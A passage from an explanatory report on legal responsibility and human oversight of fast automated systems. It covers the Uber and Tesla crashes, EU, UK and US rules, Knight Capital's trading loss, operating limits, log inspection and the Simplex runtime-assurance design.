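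The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. At the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds from the driving studies, plus 1.1 seconds' lead for full braking, a driver would have had to notice Herzberg nearly four seconds before impact, from about 74 metres. The dashcam video shows Herzberg only for the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests. The NTSB's conclusion is plausible, though the driver would have had less time to spare than the 5.6 seconds of radar detection might suggest.

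Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

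The driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she really was looking away. The NTSB put her inattention first in its statement of probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A criminal court could simply ask whether the driver had grossly failed to watch the road. At Uber, different people had chosen the one-second delay, left the Volvo system off and reduced the crew, and none of those choices looks like a homicide on its own.

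The upstream choices were also easier to correct. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That is the company's own estimate, made with knowledge of the crash, but Uber could have made its other changes without knowing about this particular pedestrian. It kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it let Volvo's braking system run alongside its own.

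### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides

A civil jury can divide responsibility between the driver and the carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is an AI driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

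In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla is punishment rather than compensation.

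The plaintiffs' case concerned decisions Tesla had made long before the crash, so nobody had to prove that the company could have intervened in the last seconds. On appeal, they argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the name and promotion of Autopilot had misled the driver, McGee, about its safety, and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

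The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business groups in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The three states' attorneys general also want the court to throw the judgment out. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court won't do that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

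The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest request to vacate the verdict. Even if the verdict stands, it gives other manufacturers limited guidance, because they can't tell from a percentage which design decision or which sentence of marketing made Tesla a third responsible, or what would have reduced its share to zero.

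### Naming the responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility before a car is on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the car drives. The entity must show that it is of good repute, competent and sufficiently funded for the role. Regulators can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information from them can also be a crime.

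The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the driving, such as speeding or careless driving. They still have other duties, including insurance. The immunity ends if the car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and the user fails to respond within the period allowed.

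The length of that period therefore determines who is legally responsible for a late response. If the period were set at the median takeover time, about half of drivers would become legally responsible again before they had taken over. To prevent this, the Act requires that the period be long enough for the user to prepare to take over, and that the car be able to deal safely with a user who never responds.

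The immunity would probably not have protected Uber's safety driver, because it applies only to cars that don't need a driver's attention, and her prototype did. No one in Britain can rely on the immunity yet. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

California began with the narrower problem of traffic tickets. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite. Since July 2026, state law has let an officer send a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Repeated notices could therefore take a fleet off the road, though a single one may have little effect.

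This arguably gives the manufacturer the right incentive. A ticket punishes one bad turn, but every car in the fleet runs the same software and will repeat the turn until somebody changes the software. US regulators took a comparable approach to electronic trading, where the market access rule makes brokers responsible for controls on the orders they send. Neither the British nor the Californian scheme helps with a car like McGee's, which legally still has a driver.

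### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires *providers*, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include AI safety components in electricity supply and many AI-based medical devices. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible. It must also identify any measures that the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, should put in place.

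The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is going wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

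Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. The division of duties between provider and deployer resembles the one between the maker of the warehouse arm and the warehouse manager. Even if the provider supplies a stop button, the deployer must make sure that somebody is there to press it and is allowed to do so without calling anyone first.

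If a grid company used AI to switch shunt reactors like Spain's within a fraction of a second, no engineer could approve each decision. An engineer could still read the record afterwards, notice an odd pattern and return the reactors to manual control. The stop function would also need careful design, because a halt that disconnected every reactor would raise the voltage and could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. The safe state might be to leave every reactor in its current position until staff take over.

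Whether such a system complies depends on how strictly one reads Article 14, which says an overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". The rest of the article makes it hard to read this as requiring enough time to override each output, a requirement no fast controller could meet. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's autonomy and context, and the provider can build measures into the machine. The article's one explicit rule about approving individual results covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If Article 14 already required human approval of every action, that rule would be largely unnecessary.

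A provider can probably comply without having a person check each action, provided that built-in limits control the fast risks and people can change or stop the system's operation on a slower timescale. Just having somebody watch isn't enough, because a person who is bound to be too slow can't oversee the system "effectively". No court has yet ruled on this.

As of December 2026, the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to anyone, so courts will not be able to enforce them for some time. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

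The Act also leaves out some of the fastest systems. It does not cover military AI. Cars come under separate type-approval rules, and the Act's AI requirements affect carmakers only once lawmakers add them to those rules. The Omnibus negotiators likewise preferred to regulate machinery, such as the warehouse arm, mainly through machinery law.

### Compensation and machine safety in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Two identical robot arms in the same warehouse could therefore fall under different rules if one went on the market in October 2026 and the other in January 2027. EU countries also have to write the new directive into national law. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

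The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety, so it remains responsible for as long as it controls the software.

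Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. That could defeat the worker with the broken wrist, who has no access to the arm's software or records. Several rules make it easier for her:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
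- The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. Matthias worried about harm from machines that learn. The directive helps victims of such harm by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale when they judge whether it was safe enough.

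The directive would also have divided the damages in *Benavides* differently. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to a victim doesn't shrink because a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the harm. The victims could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The victims would get no punitive damages, however. The company whose payment agent sent €48,000 to a fraudster could not use the directive, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data.

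The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets requirements meant to prevent machines from causing harm. If a machine's behaviour can evolve or it works with some autonomy, the manufacturer must ensure that the control system keeps it within its defined task and movement space and records data on its safety-related decisions. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. An independent body must assess any safety component that relies on continually evolving machine learning.

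Mobile machines that drive themselves need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine, stop it remotely and restart it. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop device if the device wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. The manufacturer then has to control the danger some other way.

### Human judgment over weapons

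Directive 3000.09 governs the US military's autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI. It dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

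The directive doesn't fix a level of human judgment. The US government explained at international talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manually controlling each shot. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment before launch. The weapon must then finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, break off the attack, or ask for further instructions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also notes that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

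In addition to the usual testing, the U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. For example, a weapon that protects a crewed ship or a staffed base from incoming missiles does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only objects, not people, as targets.

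The exemption is partly justified, because a ship's crew can't debate each missile, and the limits on target and place largely replace a person's judgment. But those limits depend on correct identification. In 2003, a US Patriot battery, which used conventional automation, mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. An operator supervising such a weapon may be able to switch it off between engagements but still have almost no chance of correcting an individual error.

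CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons the directive has covered, so outsiders would struggle to judge the effect of a new version.

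Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants them to cover both the software that combines sensor data and picks targets and the drone that strikes. That would matter for responsibility because, if software picks the target and a person only releases the weapon, a rule that covers only the weapon can miss the decision that determined who died.

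Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the department how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. A Senate panel has approved its own legislation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Under the June memorandum, companies also need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The military understandably does not want a supplier to switch off its equipment during a war. But a designer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery would need permission to fix it, so responsibility for the delay ought to pass to whoever can grant that permission.

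Targeting doctrine is changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the revision describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon.

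In December 2026, the position under each set of rules is as follows:

| Rule | Who answers | For what | On what proof | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona criminal law, as in Tempe | The safety driver | Endangering the pedestrian | Her guilty plea; at trial, proof beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |
| US product liability, as in *Benavides* | Tesla (33 percent) and the driver (67 percent) | Defects and misleading claims; careless driving | More likely than not, with a higher standard for punitive damages | Yes, but the appeal is open |
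| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised self-driving entity | How the car drives itself | Failure to meet the conditions of authorisation | Planned for late 2027 |
| California's notices | The manufacturer | Traffic violations by a driverless car | A police officer's notice | Since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, with linked duties for the deployer | Making effective oversight possible | Technical documents, tests and records | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
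| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes importers or others | Harm from defective products, including software | Defect, harm and causation, with presumptions that help the victim | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer | Keeping the machine within its task and space | A conformity assessment, sometimes independent | From 20 January 2027 |
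| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior reviewers, commanders and operators | Approving and using weapons with appropriate judgment | Internal tests and reviews; victims have no claim under it | Yes, with a revision ordered |

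## Setting operating limits before use and revising them afterwards

Most of these rules call for a company to restrict a machine before switching it on, but let the company choose the restrictions. *Operating limits* are the conditions and ranges of action within which a system is authorised to act without human approval. They suit fast machines because a controller can check a number, such as a maximum order size, thousands of times a second. Deciding what to measure and where to set the limit is harder.

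### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was conventional software with no AI. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, the trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

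Power Peg depended on a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it. In July 2012 the company wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

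The programme opened on 1 August. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts or assigned anyone to monitor them, and staff generally didn't read them. People had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss, compared with little more than a minute in the Spanish control room.

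Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million completed trades. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and had to buy them back. Knight lost more than $460 million.

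A cap on Knight's total position could have stopped this early. The two positions add up to a *gross position* of $6.65 billion. If that grew at a steady pace over the 45 minutes, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have reached a $100 million cap after about 41 seconds. Had losses grown in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The true pace was surely uneven, partly because the attempted repair made things worse, so the position might have reached the cap sooner or later than this, but it would still have stopped at about $100 million.

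The company would also have needed to cap the gross position rather than the *net position*, which subtracts the short sales from the purchases. The net position was only about $350 million at the end. On the same assumption, it would have taken nearly 13 minutes to reach a $100 million cap, and the gross position would have reached $1.9 billion by then.

Knight had limits, but none could stop the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which Knight hadn't linked to anything that blocked orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed that limit in under a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen at the open. The screen gave no alerts, didn't show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. A price control blocked some orders that were too far from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders received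 before the open, which included all 212 orders.

A cap on the size of each order probably wouldn't have helped either. The average execution was only about 100 shares, so each trade looked ordinary and the error was clear only from the total.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. Other controls must stop orders that have an erroneous price or size or appear to be duplicates. The final rule, published in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), gives the broker direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, with limited exceptions. The broker must review them at least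 once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Knight's monitoring screen couldn't satisfy this rule, because it showed positions only after the trades had happened. The company's reviewers missed the problem. They listed the existing controls, confirmed that each one worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, which isn't the same as complying. (He hadn't noticed the difference.)

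Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. An SEC official said brokers should ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned, and what would then limit the harm. Asking these questions is a better way to review a system than checking a list of controls, because it can reveal that a control is missing.

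### Choosing and testing the limits

An organisation that wants to set limits for a fast system can follow these steps:

1. Write down where and when the system may operate, and treat everything else as forbidden.
2. Cap the size of each action, the rate of actions and their running total.
3. Cause faults on purpose and check that the caps hold.
4. Release the system in stages, with tighter caps at first.
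5. Name the people who may change a limit, and make temporary changes expire.
6. Record enough to reconstruct what happened and which limits were in force.

Size, rate and total need separate caps because a system can stay within any two and still do harm through the other.

| System | Size of one action | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-trading system | Value of one order | Orders per second | Gross position, including open orders |
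| Payment agent | Amount of one payment | Payments per hour | Money sent to new accounts in a day |
| Insulin pump | Largest single dose | Insulin per hour | Insulin still active in the body |
| Warehouse arm | Grip force | How quickly the force may rise | How long it may keep pressing |

A cap is useful if it is high enough for the system's normal work and low enough that the organisation could tolerate the harm from a failure. Suppose a trading router normally needs positions of up to $80 million and its owner could survive losing control of $200 million. A $100 million cap would then protect the owner and rarely interrupt normal trading. If the router normally needs $2 billion, no cap can allow normal trading and also keep that owner safe, so the owner has to trade less or not at all. The cap also has to count actions already under way. Knight had position limits for some trading groups,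 but the limits did not count orders it had sent that were still unfilled.

Testers should check whether operating limits still hold after something breaks, because tests of normal operation provide little evidence of this. They should freeze a sensor, send the same message twice, delay the data, and leave old software on one server. Simulation only approximates real friction, wear and human behaviour, so a physical machine needs a wider safety margin in its first runs outside simulation.

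EU law already requires most of this for trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses.

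Staged release works only if each stage exposes the new system to real work. Knight installed its code in stages, a few servers at a time, from 27 July. But the programme the code was written for didn't open until 1 August, so the earlier stages could hardly have shown how the router would handle the programme's orders. It would have been safer to send the first day's orders through one server with a very low cap, then compare the orders that went in with those that came out.

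Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 orders has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first 1,000, so a firm that widens the limits after that many orders without a fault has learned very little about faults that rare.

### How trading firms apply their limits now

US and EU rules both require firms to block bad orders before they reach the market, but the EU rules specify in more detail how firms must do it.

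| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What firms must block | Orders that breach total credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates | Orders that breach limits on price, value, volume, number of messages or repeated execution |
| Who controls the limits | The broker, directly and exclusively, with limited exceptions | The firm, even when it uses another company's software |
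| New software | A general duty to manage risk, which the SEC applied to Knight's handling of new code | Specific rules on testing, authorisation and initial limits |
| Regular review | At least yearly, with the chief executive's certificate | Yearly self-assessment, with senior management's approval |

The EU's limit on repeated execution is unusual because it requires a human decision while the system is in use. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it on again. Between these decisions, the strategy can still trade faster than anyone could follow.

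Firms in both places still apply these rules unevenly. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes thresholds that were unreasonable for the firm's business and controls that exempted certain types of order. Some firms had no adequate procedure for approving changes to credit limits during the day or for reversing temporary changes. Others relied on several separate controls without considering them together. Knight had made versions of most of these mistakes thirteen years earlier. FINRA doesn't say how many firms it found making them, so readers can't tell from the report whether they have become less common.

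In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated a review of these controls after a flash crash in Nordic share markets in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the basket, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Britain's financial regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it.

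Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms in the review had controls, but they often implemented and governed them differently, and not always robustly. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes a *soft block*, which warns a trader who may then go ahead, from a *hard block*, which neither the trader nor the trader's desk can override. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones, and any change to the block should involve the risk and compliance departments.

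ESMA also expects firms to use essentially the counter that Power Peg had lost, comparing the running total of an algorithm's small orders with the original order so that the algorithm can't get stuck in a loop.

AI makes limits harder to choose. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks and other AI methods to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to consider the full range of these signals when they set their limits. The EU AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's human oversight requirement doesn't apply to it. In the US, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that autonomous AI agents may need new forms of oversight, including tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can access.

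### Insulin pumps and limits that patients set

Patients help set the limits in automated insulin delivery. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. A system that runs every five minutes makes 288 dosing decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. Most of the algorithms are conventional, though some adapt to the patient over time.

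Several parties limit what the Omnipod 5 insulin pump can do. When it went on sale in the US in 2022, the manufacturer's range, which had passed regulatory review, allowed glucose targets from 110 to 150 milligrams per decilitre, in steps of 10. The patient and clinician chose a target within that range, and the algorithm calculated each dose.

The running total matters as much for insulin as it did for Knight. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a series of small doses can be dangerous even if each is harmless on its own. Automated systems therefore estimate how much insulin from earlier doses is still active and allow for it when they calculate the next dose.

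The clinician and patient revise the settings at later appointments. They usually look at about two weeks of readings, including the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 and the times of day when it fell too low. No one has to examine the thousands of separate dosing decisions. If glucose often fell too low at three in the morning, they can raise the target for those hours.

Most automated insulin systems need the user to announce meals, and some users work around the system by announcing meals they aren't eating to get more insulin. A trader who splits a blocked order into smaller ones is doing something similar. Forbidding the workaround may be necessary, but its use is also evidence that the glucose target or another setting doesn't suit the person.

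### Approving software changes in advance

A limit can also apply to changes in the system itself. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness before the manufacturer makes it. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

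Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an insulin algorithm might plan to retrain its glucose-prediction model every year. The plan could allow the new model's release only if it predicted low glucose at least as well as the old one in every age group. A change outside the plan, such as offering the device to a new group of patients, would still need its own review.

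The FDA can give a manufacturer's engineers permission in advance to update a model, provided each new version passes an agreed test. This spares the FDA from repeating much the same review every year, and the manufacturer has to commit to the test before it knows whether the new model will pass. But the FDA has to judge the test before the new model exists. If the test leaves out a group of patients or a type of error, every later update can pass with the same defect.

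### Reading the records of a system that acts too fast

Inspection, the middle step in the cycle of anticipatory oversight, is difficult with a fast system because there are so many decisions to inspect. A controller that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 86.4 million a day.

Suppose a controller makes 86.4 million decisions a day, and an inspector picks 300 of them at random and finds no faults. If 1 percent of all decisions were faulty, a sample of 300 would still contain no faults about 5 percent of the time. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean almost 864,000 faults a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one fault a day, she would have to check about 260 million decisions, or three days of the controller's entire output, without finding a fault.

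Inspecting random decisions also works poorly, because a fault rarely consists of a single decision. If the warehouse arm crushes something for a fifth of a second, the fault is spread over 200 consecutive commands, each of which may look normal. If this happens once a day, a random sample of 300 of the day's commands has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of including at least one of those 200, and the inspector might not recognise it as part of a fault.

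A whole *episode*, such as one lift from first contact to release, is a better unit to review than a single command. The inspector can see what the arm picked up, how the force changed and how the lift ended, so she can tell whether it went badly. If the arm makes 10,000 lifts a day, software can rank them by peak force and show her the 20 highest. She should also review some lifts chosen at random, because the ranking finds only the kinds of trouble that someone anticipated. Even if 300 randomly chosen lifts show no faults, the fault rate could still be about 1 percent, just as it could after 300 clean commands. For lifts, that rate would mean about 100 bad ones a day.

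A reviewer who sampled 300 of Knight's 4 million executions would mostly have seen small, unremarkable trades, but following a single customer's order from beginning to end would have revealed nearly 19,000 executions on average.

To reconstruct an episode, investigators need the sensor readings, the actions, the software version and the limits in force at the time, all timestamped by synchronised clocks. They also need to distinguish between possible sources of a problem. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position came from because the account holding it mixed positions from several sources. RTS 6 requires trading firms to record each material software change, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

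Companies usually have enough storage to log every decision. At 100 bytes per decision, the controller's full log takes up less than 9 gigabytes a day. A company could keep the full log for a few weeks, and the records from around alarms, near misses and limit changes for years.

### When to tighten a limit or withdraw permission

A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm, such as a grip that reached 95 percent of its limit on something that wasn't a crate. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they review it. If a limit never triggers, either the system behaves well or the limit is too high to matter. People will probably get used to overriding a limit that triggers every hour. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released a blocked order and that a supervisor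 check their reasons separately.

After an incident, the company also has to check whether its other systems could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of Knight's trading desks went on using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. It didn't examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and less than ten months later one of them did. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the problem that had occurred.

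*Drift* is gradual change in a machine, its surroundings or its software. It is easy to miss if each review compares this week only with last week. If worn grip pads make a robot arm press 1 percent harder every week, no weekly report looks alarming, but after a year the arm presses about 68 percent harder than at the start. Reviewers should therefore compare current behaviour with the behaviour that the approver originally accepted. ESMA warns of the same problem in software, where small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The comparison also matters for devices that manufacturers update under a plan approved in advance.

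People should decide beforehand what will make them withdraw a system's permission to operate. For the warehouse arm, one injury, two unexplained grips in a month or a failed sensor test might each be enough. The manager could also withdraw permission only in part, by halving the arm's speed or keeping people out of the area until the engineers find the cause. The SEC thought Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they kept looking for the fault while the router continued to trade.

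It should be easier to tighten a limit than to loosen one. Tightening a limit by mistake usually reduces output, so one operator can be allowed to do it alone. Loosening a limit can hurt someone, so it should require a stated reason, a second person's approval and a new test. If a supplier runs a trading firm's software, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects the firm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

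### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main weakness of operating limits is that they cover only what someone foresaw. Nobody at Knight Capital imagined that a function abandoned in 2003 would start trading again in 2012, so the firm could not have written a rule against it.

The objection is weaker against limits on outcomes than against limits on causes. A rule such as "don't leave old code on a server" prevents only the failures its author thought of. A cap on gross position stops a runaway router whether the cause is old code, test data or a neural network that has learned something strange. This is a good reason to put the firmest limits on totals, as close as possible to the point where the system affects the world.

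But someone still has to foresee which outcome matters. Spain's automatic grid defence monitored frequency, but the problem was voltage. A maximum insulin dose does not protect a patient whose tubing has come loose, because that patient is getting too little insulin. Many limits guard against a machine doing too much but don't help when it stops doing something people rely on.

Restricting the system to tested conditions covers some of the remaining cases, provided that the system can detect when it has left those conditions. A robot can detect that it is outside its permitted area, but it will find it much harder to detect that it has mistaken a person in an unusual costume for an object, because it would have to catch the mistake with the same sensors and software that made it. Systems can also cause harm together while each stays within its own limits. For example, many firms may sell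 the same shares at once, which exchanges deal with through market-wide halts.

An organisation can reduce the gaps in its operating limits by asking people outside the design team, including those who work beside the machine, what harm the machine could do that no existing limit would stop. Their answers will still be incomplete. The organisation can reasonably go ahead and learn from experience if the worst remaining harm is a spoiled crate, but if someone could die, it should keep people out of the machine's reach until it has better evidence.

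## Checking each action automatically

A fixed limit does not adjust to the situation. A warehouse robot driving at 2 metres per second is safe in an empty aisle but dangerous one metre from a wall, and a speed limit low enough to be safe near the wall would slow the robot everywhere. *Runtime assurance* is automatic monitoring that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system is running. It checks each action against the robot's current position and speed, so it lets the robot drive fast in the aisle and brakes it near the wall.

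A broker can reject an order that would breach a cap, but a robot keeps rolling after it gets the command to stop. The check on a physical machine therefore has to allow for how far the machine will move before it stops.

### The Simplex architecture

A common design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has three parts:

- A capable controller does the work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has proved that it is safe.
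- A *fallback controller* is a simple, well-understood controller that takes over when the monitor judges the main one unsafe.
- A monitor determines which of the two controls the machine.

In each control loop:

1. The monitor reads the sensors and works out the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The capable controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
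4. If the fallback could still recover the machine from the predicted state, the action goes ahead.
5. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.
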